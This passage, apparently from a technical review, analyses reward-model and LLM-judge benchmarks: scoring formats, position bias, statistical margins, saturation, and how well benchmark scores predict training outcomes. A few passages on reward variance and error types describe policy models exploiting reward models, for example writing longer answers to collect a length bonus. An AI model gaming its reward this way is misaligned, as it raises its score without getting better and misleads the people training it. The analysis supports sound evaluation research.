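The same ability produces very different scores under these formats. In the normal model above, a reward model that is right on 95% of pairs passes about 88% of items with three wrong answers and 77% of items with nine. RewardMATH and RewardBench 2 scores therefore can't be compared directly as measures of skill, because they also depend on the format.

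PPE comes closest to best-of-n selection. If the reward model scores one wrong answer above the other 31, it selects that answer, however well it ranks the rest. But the test is easier to pass when most answers are correct. If 24 of the 32 are correct, a random choice succeeds 75% of the time, and the reward model can rank some correct answers below wrong ones without penalty if its top choice is correct. PPE also reports pairwise measures, which would reveal such errors.

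Adding wrong answers makes an item harder but also makes a labelling error more likely to ruin it. If each supposedly wrong answer has a 1% chance of being as good as the right one, the chance that an item contains at least one such answer is 3% with three wrong answers and 8.6% with nine. For a test of correctness, three carefully checked wrong answers are therefore better than nine doubtful ones. RewardMATH limits the risk by using problems with known results. RMB covers a wider range of tasks, but its labels record preferences, so a reward model can lose points over a matter of taste.

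### Questions with several right answers

Most benchmarks never compare two right answers, so they can't detect a reward model that strongly prefers one of them for no good reason. RewardBench 2's Ties domain tests for this with 102 questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones.

Malik and colleagues apply two tests. The first is whether every right answer scores above every wrong one. The second is whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If $C$ is the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones, the tests can be written as

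$$\min_{c\in C} r(c) > \max_{w\in W} r(w)$$

$$\min_{c\in C} r(c) - \max_{w\in W} r(w) \;>\; \max_{c\in C} r(c) - \min_{c\in C} r(c)$$

This takes the margin to be the distance from the lowest right answer to the highest wrong one. Three invented reward models show the possible outcomes:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (right) | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Green (right) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
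| Violet (right) | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Brown (wrong) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Margin between right and wrong | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Spread among right answers | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Result | Passes both tests | Passes only the first | Fails both |

Model 2 would get a perfect score on ordinary pairs, since it scores each of the three colours above brown. But the gap between its scores for red and violet is three times the gap between violet and a wrong answer. Training a policy model on these scores would strongly reward answering "red" every time.

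The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two tests, but the paper doesn't state the weights. If the first test has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, Model 1 gets 1 on this question, Model 2 gets $w$ and Model 3 gets 0, because no model can pass the second test without passing the first. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten wouldn't change these results, so a reward model's scale doesn't affect its Ties score.

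Guessing scores almost zero on a question with many answers. Some Ties questions have more than 20, according to Ai2's instructions for running the benchmark. With seven right answers and 13 wrong ones, random scores would rank all the right answers above all the wrong ones about once in 77,500 attempts. If guessing scores close to zero on Ties and 25% on the other five domains, the chance level for the overall average is about 21%.

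The effect of training data on Ties scores depended on the model that training started from. Among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the best scored 62.4% with the Tülu data, 56.0% with the Skywork data and 87.6% with both. Among those trained from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the best scored 56.1% with the Tülu data, 57.5% with the Skywork data and 60.6% with both.

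### When the order of the answers changes the verdict

To counter position bias, Tan and colleagues ask each judge to compare every JudgeBench pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. The judge earns a point if it picks the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts count as wrong, as do two ties.

This order-consistent accuracy has a different chance level from ordinary accuracy. A judge that guesses at random picks the right answer in both orders for a quarter of pairs, so it scores 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in only one of the two orders, so it scores 0%.

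The option to declare a tie complicates this further. If a guessing judge calls a tie with probability $t$ and otherwise picks either answer with equal probability, its expected score is

$$\left(\frac{1-t}{2}\right)^2 + 2\left(\frac{1-t}{2}\right)t = \frac{(1-t)(1+3t)}{4}$$

The first term is the chance of two right verdicts, and the second is the chance of one right verdict and one tie. The score peaks at 33.3% when the judge calls a tie a third of the time.

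| Way of guessing | Expected JudgeBench score |
|---|---|
| Always pick the first answer | 0% |
| Always call a tie | 0% |
| Flip a coin in each order | 25% |
| Choose at random among first, second and tie | 33.3% |
| Give each answer a random score and keep it in both orders | 50% |

Only the last kind of guesser scores 50%, which Tan and colleagues use as the baseline for random guessing. That baseline is right for reward models but too high for judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9%, which is below the baseline but higher than the score of any judge that guesses afresh in each order. Claude 3 Haiku scored 33.1%, no better than choosing at random among three options.

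Very low scores often come from a fault in the procedure, in which case they barely measure whether the judge can recognise a mistake. With a prompt that asked only for a verdict, Mistral-7B-Instruct picked the first answer in 624 of 700 comparisons and scored 7.4%. With a prompt that allowed ties, it called a tie 618 times and scored 6.6%. Another judge, Prometheus2-BGB-8x7B, gave no readable verdict in 246 comparisons.

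For a judge that never calls a tie, order-consistent accuracy equals its average accuracy over the two orders minus half its share of contradictory pairs. Using the average instead allows a fairer comparison between judges and reward models. Skywork's judge based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.4% on JudgeBench and contradicted itself on 18.9% of pairs, so its average accuracy over the two orders was 62.9%. Skywork's reward model based on the same language model scored 62.3%. The judge's sensitivity to order therefore accounts for all of the nine-point difference between the published scores.

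Tan and colleagues concluded from the published scores that reward models generally did better than judges. That is fair if developers also need consistency, but it doesn't show that the reward models were better at spotting errors. A benchmark could separate inconsistency from failure to spot errors by reporting the share of pairs a judge got right in both orders, wrong in both orders, and right in only one.

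Readers also have to check which rule produced a published score. In Nandakishore's JudgeBench results, a program that always picks the first answer scores 50%, so Nandakishore can't have used the official rule. The 61.5% listed for Qwen3-32B therefore isn't comparable with the judge scores from Tan and colleagues.

### Position bias or random variation

A judge may contradict itself because the order of the answers changed, or because language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently twice. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by repeating each comparison several times with different wordings and in both orders. Random variation between calls accounted for 76.3% of one Qwen judge's disagreements with itself and 88.5% of GPT-OSS's. For Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, order was the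 largest cause.

Swapping the answers once can't distinguish position bias from random variation. A judge with no position bias that picks the right answer 80% of the time on every call would pass JudgeBench's rule only 64% of the time. Tan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by running judges at a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next token every time, though they note that the setting may not have applied to OpenAI's o1 models.

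A lower temperature makes a judge more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of a Qwen judge from 1 to 0, variation between identical calls almost disappeared, but the judge became more sensitive to how the prompt was worded. They then had the judge vote four times on each pair, twice in each answer order. A judge that consistently favours one position splits its votes two to two, and such splits became more common at the lower temperature.

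Settling each split by a coin flip instead of counting it as an abstention shifted the estimated effect of cooling on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points. Since a coin flip is worth half a point on average, cooling must have made splits about 20 percentage points more frequent. Benchmark designers should therefore decide how to score splits before they see any results, because either rule is defensible and the choice can change which setting looks better.

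Answer order affects some judges far more often than others. In Nandakishore's tests, reversing the order of the answers changed 21.9% of the Qwen3-8B judge's decisions, compared with 0.19% of the Skywork reward model's. It changed only three of CLM's decisions, all exact ties that the program had settled by position.

### Ratings or rankings

Judges can also avoid order effects by rating each answer alone. Malik and colleagues tried both ranking and rating on RewardBench 2. A judge either saw all four answers and chose the best, or saw one answer at a time and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers then treated the ratings like a reward model's scores.

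Ratings often fail to separate answers because judges use only a few of the ten values. When the right answer ties for the top rating, the judge gets half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. This equals the average score from breaking the tie at random, so a judge that rates every answer 7 scores exactly 25%, the chance level.

Suppose a judge rates the right answer 9 and the wrong ones 9, 8 and 6. It gets half a point for the tie, although it might have told the two top-rated answers apart if it had seen them together. Ranking the answers together would test that ability, but their order could again affect the result, and four answers can appear in 24 orders, compared with two for a pair. Testing every order would take a lot of compute, but four runs are enough to put the right answer in each position once. A judge that always picked the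 first answer would then score 25% on average, or 0% if the benchmark required it to be right in all four runs.

One released set of item-level results for Malik and colleagues' benchmark covers 188 models, and only about 2% of its scores are fractions. If most of those models are reward models, the share is higher for judges, because reward models' scores have many decimal places and rarely tie.

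For each judge, Malik and colleagues report whichever prompt gave the better result. They reason that there is no agreed best way to prompt a judge, so each should be scored with the prompt that works best for it. This slightly favours judges over reward models, which have only one way to score. It also makes the results less informative for a developer who has already chosen ratings or rankings.

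The Ties domain always uses ratings, because a ranking prompt would have to include more than 20 answers. A judge's published average can therefore combine a rating-based score for Ties with ranking-based scores for the other five domains. Coarse ratings can be an advantage in Ties, because a judge that gives every right answer 10 and every wrong answer 1 passes both tests perfectly. GPT-4.1 had the third-highest Ties score among the leading models, 85.4%, although it ranked 13th overall.

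### How much a score can vary by chance

Any benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent items, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that. For a score of 64% on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the standard error is 2.6 points and the margin is 5 points either way. For the 42 coding pairs, the margin is about 15 points, so a judge that scores 64% there might have a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 79%.

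Two models tested on the same items can be compared more precisely, because only the items on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 27 more JudgeBench pairs right than GPT-4o, a lead of 7.7 points. If only one of them was right on $b+c$ pairs, $b$ for Claude and $c$ for GPT-4o, the standard error of the lead is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

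If Claude and GPT-4o differed on 101 pairs, with Claude right on 64 and GPT-4o on 37, the margin of error is 5.6 points and Claude's lead is convincing. If they differed on 201 pairs, split 114 to 87, the margin of error is 7.9 points and chance could explain the lead. Publishing each model's result on every pair would let readers make this calculation, which they can't do from two overall percentages.

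RewardBench 2's overall score is less precise than its size suggests, even though it has five times as many items as JudgeBench. The score is a plain average of six domains, so each of the 102 Ties questions counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 Focus items. Gemini 2.5 Flash's leading score of 77.2% has a margin of error of about 2.2 points if Ties questions are treated as either right or wrong. Ties and Precise Instruction Following contain 14% of the items but account for over 60% of the score's variance.

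The top eight models in those results are within 1.9 points of each other. Scoring them on the same items cancels some of the error, but their exact order is still weak evidence of which model is better. Adding 200 items to Precise Instruction Following would distinguish them better than adding 200 to Focus.

### Why nine comparisons are not nine tests

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts that each yield nine comparisons, or 11,943 in total. The nine comparisons come from just six answers about the same subject and usually involve the same error, so a reward model that doesn't know the relevant fact will probably get several of them wrong. The usual formula treats all 11,943 comparisons as independent, so the margin it would give for a reward model that scores 70%, only 0.8 points, is probably too small.

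The results of some comparisons can also determine the results of others. If a right answer in plain text beats wrong answer A but loses to wrong answer B, then B must have a higher score than A. If the Markdown version of the right answer loses to A, it must also lose to B, so that fourth comparison adds no information.

If results for the same prompt have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the score is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

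$$1 + (9-1)\rho$$

The factor is 1 with no correlation and 9 with perfect correlation. If the correlation were perfect, the nine comparisons would give no more information than one, and the margin for the reward model that scores 70% would be 2.5 points instead of 0.8.

Nandakishore handles this by resampling whole prompts. A program draws as many prompts as the original test had, at random and with replacement, keeps all the comparisons for each one, and recalculates the score. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how much the score varies. The same method suits RewardBench 2 when a researcher splits its items into pairs, since each right answer then appears in three pairs.

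CLM scored 50.8% on RM-Bench, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 52.9%, or about 2.1 points either way. The test used 70% of the prompts and weighted the four domains equally. With the same prompts and weighting, treating every comparison as independent would have given a margin of about 1.2 points. The variance was therefore about 2.8 times as large as independence would imply, so each prompt's nine comparisons carried roughly as much information as three independent ones.

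## Testing whether a benchmark score predicts results in use

A precise benchmark score can still be a poor predictor of how well a reward model will work when it selects answers or trains a policy model. To check this in a validation study, researchers score several reward models on the benchmark, use each one for best-of-n selection or training with everything else held fixed, and test the results. They calculate the correlation between the benchmark scores and the test scores. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points, one for each reward model, lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The Spearman correlation is the same measure calculated from the models' ranks instead of their scores.

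Such studies take a lot of compute. Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to run RewardBench 2 on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, but each of their PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs. Developers want a benchmark that predicts training results so that they can do fewer of these runs, but few researchers have checked whether one does, because checking requires the same runs.

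### RM-Bench's four reward models

Liu and colleagues studied the four 13-billion-parameter reward models trained on HH-RLHF, Nectar, StackExchange and Chatbot Arena votes, and four policy models trained on their scores with PPO. They compared the reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench with the policy models' results in mathematics, code and safety. For mathematics and safety they used Hard accuracy, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and for code they used Normal accuracy. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) when they used RewardBench scores instead.

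These p-values are consistent with a sample of 12 points, one for each reward model in each of the three areas. With 12 points, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. They overlap so much that the study can't show which benchmark predicts better. The 12 points also come from only four training runs, so they aren't independent. With four independent points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

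The scores used to calculate the correlation are also weak evidence. In code, the four reward models' Normal accuracies range only from 49.1% to 53.7%, so they may differ mostly by chance. In mathematics, the Nectar model had by far the highest Hard accuracy, 63.6%, but its Normal accuracy was 47.8% and its Easy accuracy 32.1%. It was favouring plain answers, which raised its Hard accuracy, and the study counted this as skill.

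Liu and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's resistance to style carries over to the policy model. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat produced policy models whose scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat evaluation, depended less on length and Markdown. But the HH-RLHF model scored 52.8% on Hard chat comparisons and the other three scored between 12.6% and 20.2%, so the trend depends heavily on one model.

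The RM-Bench paper acknowledges that the correlation may not hold for other base models, training algorithms or settings, which it kept fixed. It also found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores tended to produce better best-of-n results on HumanEval and MATH, but RM-Bench takes its code and mathematics prompts from closely related sources.

### Best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models

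Malik and colleagues tested a much larger sample of 113 reward models. They used each one to select among 16 answers to each prompt, all generated by one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The prompts came from seven tests covering mathematics, code, instruction following, factual recall, general reasoning and chat. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with average performance on these tests. If the reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.82 to 0.91. Many share a base model or training data, so the true uncertainty is larger.

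Scores in the Factuality domain best predicted the overall result. Math scores were especially useful for predicting results on the mathematics and code tests. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the lack of downstream tests of those skills.

They chose a weak generator because, when they tried stronger models, too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice among them to matter. If 8 of the 16 answers are correct, a random choice succeeds 50% of the time and a perfect reward model succeeds 100% of the time. If 15 are correct, a random choice succeeds 94% of the time. With the stronger generators, a reward model's results on one test also stopped predicting its results on another.

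This is a sensible way to compare reward models, but a developer choosing among answers from a strong model can't assume that the correlation will be as high as 0.87. Harder test questions could restore the variation without weakening the generator.

### Seventeen PPO runs

The same team then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 different reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. For comparison, a version trained with DPO on the Tulu preference data scored 60.3. The table groups the runs by how the team built the reward model. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the PPO scores.

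| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, Tulu data with or without Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tulu-based, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama-based | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

In the first group, a 19-point gap on the benchmark had almost no effect after PPO, and all nine policy models finished within 1.2 points of each other. Two Llama-based reward models with the same listed data and settings led to results 1.3 points apart, so differences this small may be chance. The deliberately bad reward models did worse, which means the benchmark could identify reward models to avoid but couldn't rank the acceptable ones.

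The correlation therefore depends on which reward models a study includes. These figures are calculated from the 17 published results:

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the worst | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| The 14 that scored 49.8 or higher | 0.66 | −0.72 |

One reward model, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark, accounts for most of the apparent agreement between benchmark scores and PPO results. Developers rarely consider using a model that bad. Among the 14 models they might consider, benchmark scores correlated negatively with PPO results but still correlated positively with results from best-of-16 selection.

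### Why the reward model's origin matters

The correlation is negative mainly because the Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and some of the worst PPO results. The top one scored 72.9 but produced a policy model that averaged 54.5, barely better than before training. A Tulu-based reward model that scored only 55.6 produced the best policy model, which averaged 60.7.

Malik and colleagues trained the top scorer from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Skywork and Tulu data for one epoch (one pass through the data). They also trained a reward model from Tulu 3 8B SFT with the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the base model. The second model scored 5.0 points lower on RewardBench 2 but led to a PPO result 5.9 points higher.

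They conclude that a reward model for PPO should share the policy model's lineage. A difference in lineage can matter even when it is small, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The gap remained when they reduced the penalty that keeps the policy model close to its starting point.

The prompts used to train the reward model also mattered. Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data led to results about 2 points below the first group's average, compared with 4.5 points for the Llama-based ones. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu data, so the Skywork-only reward models had to score answers to prompts less like those they were trained on.

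The experiment doesn't show why lineage has this effect. The Llama-based reward models did very well at choosing among Tulu's answers in best-of-16 selection, so they could evidently judge the policy model's ordinary output. The problem must come from something specific to training, such as the new kinds of answers the policy model learns to write or the size of the differences between rewards.

Malik and colleagues regard high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good PPO results. They advise developers to take the training data and settings of a high-scoring reward model and apply them to a model from the policy model's own lineage, instead of using the high-scoring model itself. For best-of-n selection, they still consider the benchmark a useful guide to choosing a finished reward model.

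### Equal accuracy, different results

In an experiment with a known standard of quality, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined how closely accuracy and training results are linked. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn played the part of the true reward, and the other nine were imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy model achieved:

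$$\text{Share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy model, $\pi$ is the policy model optimised with the substitute reward, and $\pi^*$ is the one optimised with the true reward. The Spearman correlation between accuracy on RewardBench's answers and the results was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. Policy models could still perform quite differently when their reward models were about equally accurate.

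To see what accuracy should predict, Wen and colleagues considered a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent random noise. If both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$, pairwise accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}}$$

where $\pi$ is the usual constant. (The paper solves an equivalent integral numerically.) When the policy model finds an answer that scores one point higher, the expected improvement in true reward is $\rho^2$ points. This is 0.10 at 60% accuracy, 0.50 at 75% and 0.90 at 90%.

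The experiment produced reward models of similar accuracy, but as optimisation became stronger, the true reward levelled off with some and fell with others. Accuracy was therefore not enough to predict how much of a gain was real, as it would have been if all errors were random noise.

Style bias is a systematic error. A reward model that adds a bonus for length may be as accurate as one that makes scattered mistakes, but a policy model trained on its scores can get the bonus on every prompt by writing longer answers. Best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged, exposes this bias less.

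*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows the same contrast in a more recent experiment. It compares several ways of training reward models, using a larger reward model as the standard of quality. Three of the methods gave similar results under best-of-n selection, but with two of them the policy model soon got worse during PPO as it learned to exploit the reward model.

### Reward variance

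Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this can make even a perfectly accurate reward model train a policy model slowly. What matters is the reward variance, or how widely the scores vary among the answers that the policy model is likely to write:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

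where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward for the policy model's answers to prompt $x$. If likely answers get nearly equal rewards, training has little reason to make one more probable than another. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises this minimum time tenfold.

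A small example shows how this works. Suppose a policy model writes a correct answer half the time, a subtly wrong one half the time and gibberish almost never. Three invented reward models score these answers on the same scale from −1 to 1:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Subtly wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Gibberish | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
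| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

If $p$ is the probability of the correct answer and $\Delta$ its lead over the subtly wrong one, the simplest form of policy training raises the log-odds of the correct answer at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

Model B therefore trains the policy model 10 times as fast as Model A, and Model C 20 times as fast. Model C wrongly prefers gibberish to the subtly wrong answer, but the policy model almost never writes gibberish, so the mistake has little effect. Some training algorithms rescale the rewards for each prompt, which would remove much of the speed difference here.

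By the same reasoning, training on the scores for the Schrödinger's cat answers would initially push a model towards adding the decorative clause 19 times as hard as towards getting the physics right.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the true reward. They compared five ordinary reward models with one that ranked every answer exactly as ArmoRM did but compressed the differences between scores. The perfectly accurate reward model improved the Pythia model more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs, an imperfect reward model worked better than ArmoRM.

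Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy model's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because one of the reward models was designed to have perfect accuracy but low variance, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is usually harmful.

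Razin and colleagues argue that accuracy protects against reward hacking, in which a policy model raises its score without getting better. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy model they tried. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate. They also found that the best reward model differed between policy models, because variance depends on which answers a policy model tends to write. This might help explain the lineage effect, but Malik and colleagues don't report the variances needed to test this.

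The argument doesn't apply to best-of-n selection, where only the order of the scores matters. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there, however small its margins.

### Which mistakes matter for training

If some mistakes do more damage than others, a benchmark could weight them differently. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) divides reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. An error is usually benign if the policy model almost never writes the misscored answer, as with Model C's score for gibberish, or if the answer's reward is below average anyway.

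A reward model's error can help training if it gives a mediocre answer too low a reward. When the policy model produces a mediocre answer more often than the best one, training can make the mediocre answer even more common and then stall. Scoring that answer too low steers the policy model away from it. By the same logic, a reward model that scores a common, nearly correct answer too highly may slow learning even if it ranks the best answer first.

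Shang and colleagues built versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by its likely harm. These measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, across several datasets and the Llama, OLMo and Qwen model families, but in some cases the correlation was still weak. Calculating them requires knowing which answers a particular policy model is likely to write, so no single number on a public leaderboard can suit every developer.

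This work supports using subtle errors in benchmarks, as does an experiment in which Wen and colleagues varied the quality of the answers in each pair. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the chosen answer was among the best available and the rejected one was of middling quality. For best-of-n selection, the most useful pairs combined a middling answer with a poor one. A benchmark for PPO therefore needs wrong answers that are close to right, while larger mistakes can also be useful in a benchmark for best-of-n selection.

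The study also found some support for testing several answers per prompt. Measuring accuracy over five answers instead of two raised its correlation with results from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n selection and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The improvement is small compared with the uncertainty in the two-answer figures.

### Human votes on the trained models

All these experiments measure results with automatic tests or another reward model. Frick and colleagues instead asked people to compare the trained models. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the team used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and an answer from a randomly selected rank as the rejected one. They trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO, then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

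Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of the trained models' ratings, with a reported correlation of 0.77. Because the test used only nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team tried 12 measures across 12 domains, and with so many candidates, some will correlate well with nine results by luck.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. The team had deliberately picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left a narrow range of scores for it to predict from. Five of the nine also appear in RM-Bench's launch results:

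| Reward model used for training | RM-Bench average | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 67.1 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 69.0 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 1176 |
| InternLM2-20B | 68.3 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 69.5 | 1172 |

The untrained Llama model was rated 1178, so three of these five reward models brought no measurable improvement. The correlation between the two columns is −0.61, but five models with scores within three points of each other are too few to show that RM-Bench scores are misleading. They do show that the top RM-Bench score at launch did not guarantee a better policy model.

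The choice of statistic can also make a small study look more convincing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, reports values of 0.92 for best-of-n selection and 0.93 for PPO on NDCG, a ranking measure. The Spearman correlations for the same rankings are only 0.26 and 0.37. Two older benchmarks had NDCG values of at least 0.65 despite Spearman correlations of 0.14 or less, so a high NDCG doesn't necessarily indicate good prediction.

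### Evidence on correctness and style

Few of these results isolate the parts of a benchmark that test correctness rather than style. Wen and colleagues come close by calculating a separate correlation for each RewardBench section. Accuracy on Chat-Hard predicted results on ordinary chat prompts better than accuracy on Chat did, with Spearman correlations of 0.68 against 0.53 for best-of-n selection and 0.50 against 0.35 for PPO. This suggests that harder pairs are more informative even about easy prompts. But Safety accuracy predicted PPO results better still, with a correlation of 0.61, and another reward model judged which answers were better, so the experiment didn't directly measure factual correctness.

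Frick and colleagues repeated their analysis after adjusting the users' ratings for style. The ratings' correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on the correctness data didn't change. One would expect this if votes predict ratings partly because voters and users like similar styles, but the drop was small and the sample was the same nine models.

A judge can be checked more directly because it can output reasons with its verdict. *R-Align* (2026) compares two ways of scoring judges used to train policy models. A score that counted only correct verdicts predicted the training results poorly. A score that also took into account whether the judge's reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on the HelpSteer3 benchmark. Judges that pick the right answer for a bad reason are apparently less useful for training.

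## Saturation, contamination and building harder pairs

A benchmark can help a developer choose between reward models only if the models score differently on it. Once the leading models all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated. High scores can mean that reward models have improved, but they can also mean that the models were trained on the test prompts or learned the conventions of one benchmark.

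### Scores at launch and since

The largest jump came in July 2025 with the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), none of which has more than 8 billion parameters. The team trained the main version on 26 million preference pairs and an experimental one on 40 million. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) described a judge that follows a written procedure and consults checklists and tools as needed. The table compares their scores, in percent, with the launch results and Nandakishore's tests.

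| Benchmark and launch date | Best at launch | Skywork V2, 26M pairs (July 2025) | Skywork V2, 40M pairs (July 2025) | Skill-RM (June 2026) | Nandakishore (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, March 2024 | 82.7 | 96.4 | 97.8 | – | 97.6 |
| RM-Bench, October 2024 | 70.1 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 91.5 | 92.3 |
| JudgeBench, October 2024 | 64.3 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 85.2 | 76.4 |
| RewardBench 2, June 2025 | 77.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

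The scores within each row were not all produced the same way. The launch figure for RewardBench is Starling-RM-34B's average on the four core sections, taken from the June 2024 version of the paper. The launch figure for JudgeBench is the best reward model's score, although judges that reason at length already scored higher. Nandakishore used 70% of each benchmark's items and left out the Ties domain of RewardBench 2. Skill-RM's JudgeBench score comes from a different language model than its other two. All the later scores come from systems built on openly available models, so the best proprietary models of late 2026 may do better.

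The averaging method can also change the ranking. JudgeBench's official score counts every pair equally, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues averaged the four category scores, which gives the 42 coding pairs as much weight as the 154 knowledge pairs. On their average, o3-mini at high reasoning effort beats the 40-million-pair Skywork model by 86.2% to 83.4%. When every pair counts equally, the Skywork model wins by 286 pairs to 283, or 81.7% to 80.9%. Wang (2025) spotted the discrepancy in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Chen and colleagues list these category averages for older models beside their own results, so leads of a few points in their JudgeBench comparison mean little.

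Reward models have almost no room left to improve on RewardBench and RM-Bench. If four-fifths of the items that Land and Bikel flagged have bad labels, a perfect reward model would score about 97 to 98% on RewardBench and 95 to 97% on RM-Bench, depending on how many of those labels are wrong and how many are subjective. The 40-million-pair model already scores within both ranges.

RewardBench 2 is partly saturated. One model scores 99.2% on Focus and 97.3% on Safety, which together make up 945 of the 1,865 items, but only 67.8% on Precise Instruction Following. About half the benchmark therefore does little to distinguish the leading reward models.

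### How far the benchmarks agree

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared the RewardBench scores of 31 open reward models with their averages on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, the averages sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes hardly changed. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data, so the top 20 represented only a few independent attempts.

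The last column below is the average over RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Average of six newer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o, a judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 63.5 |
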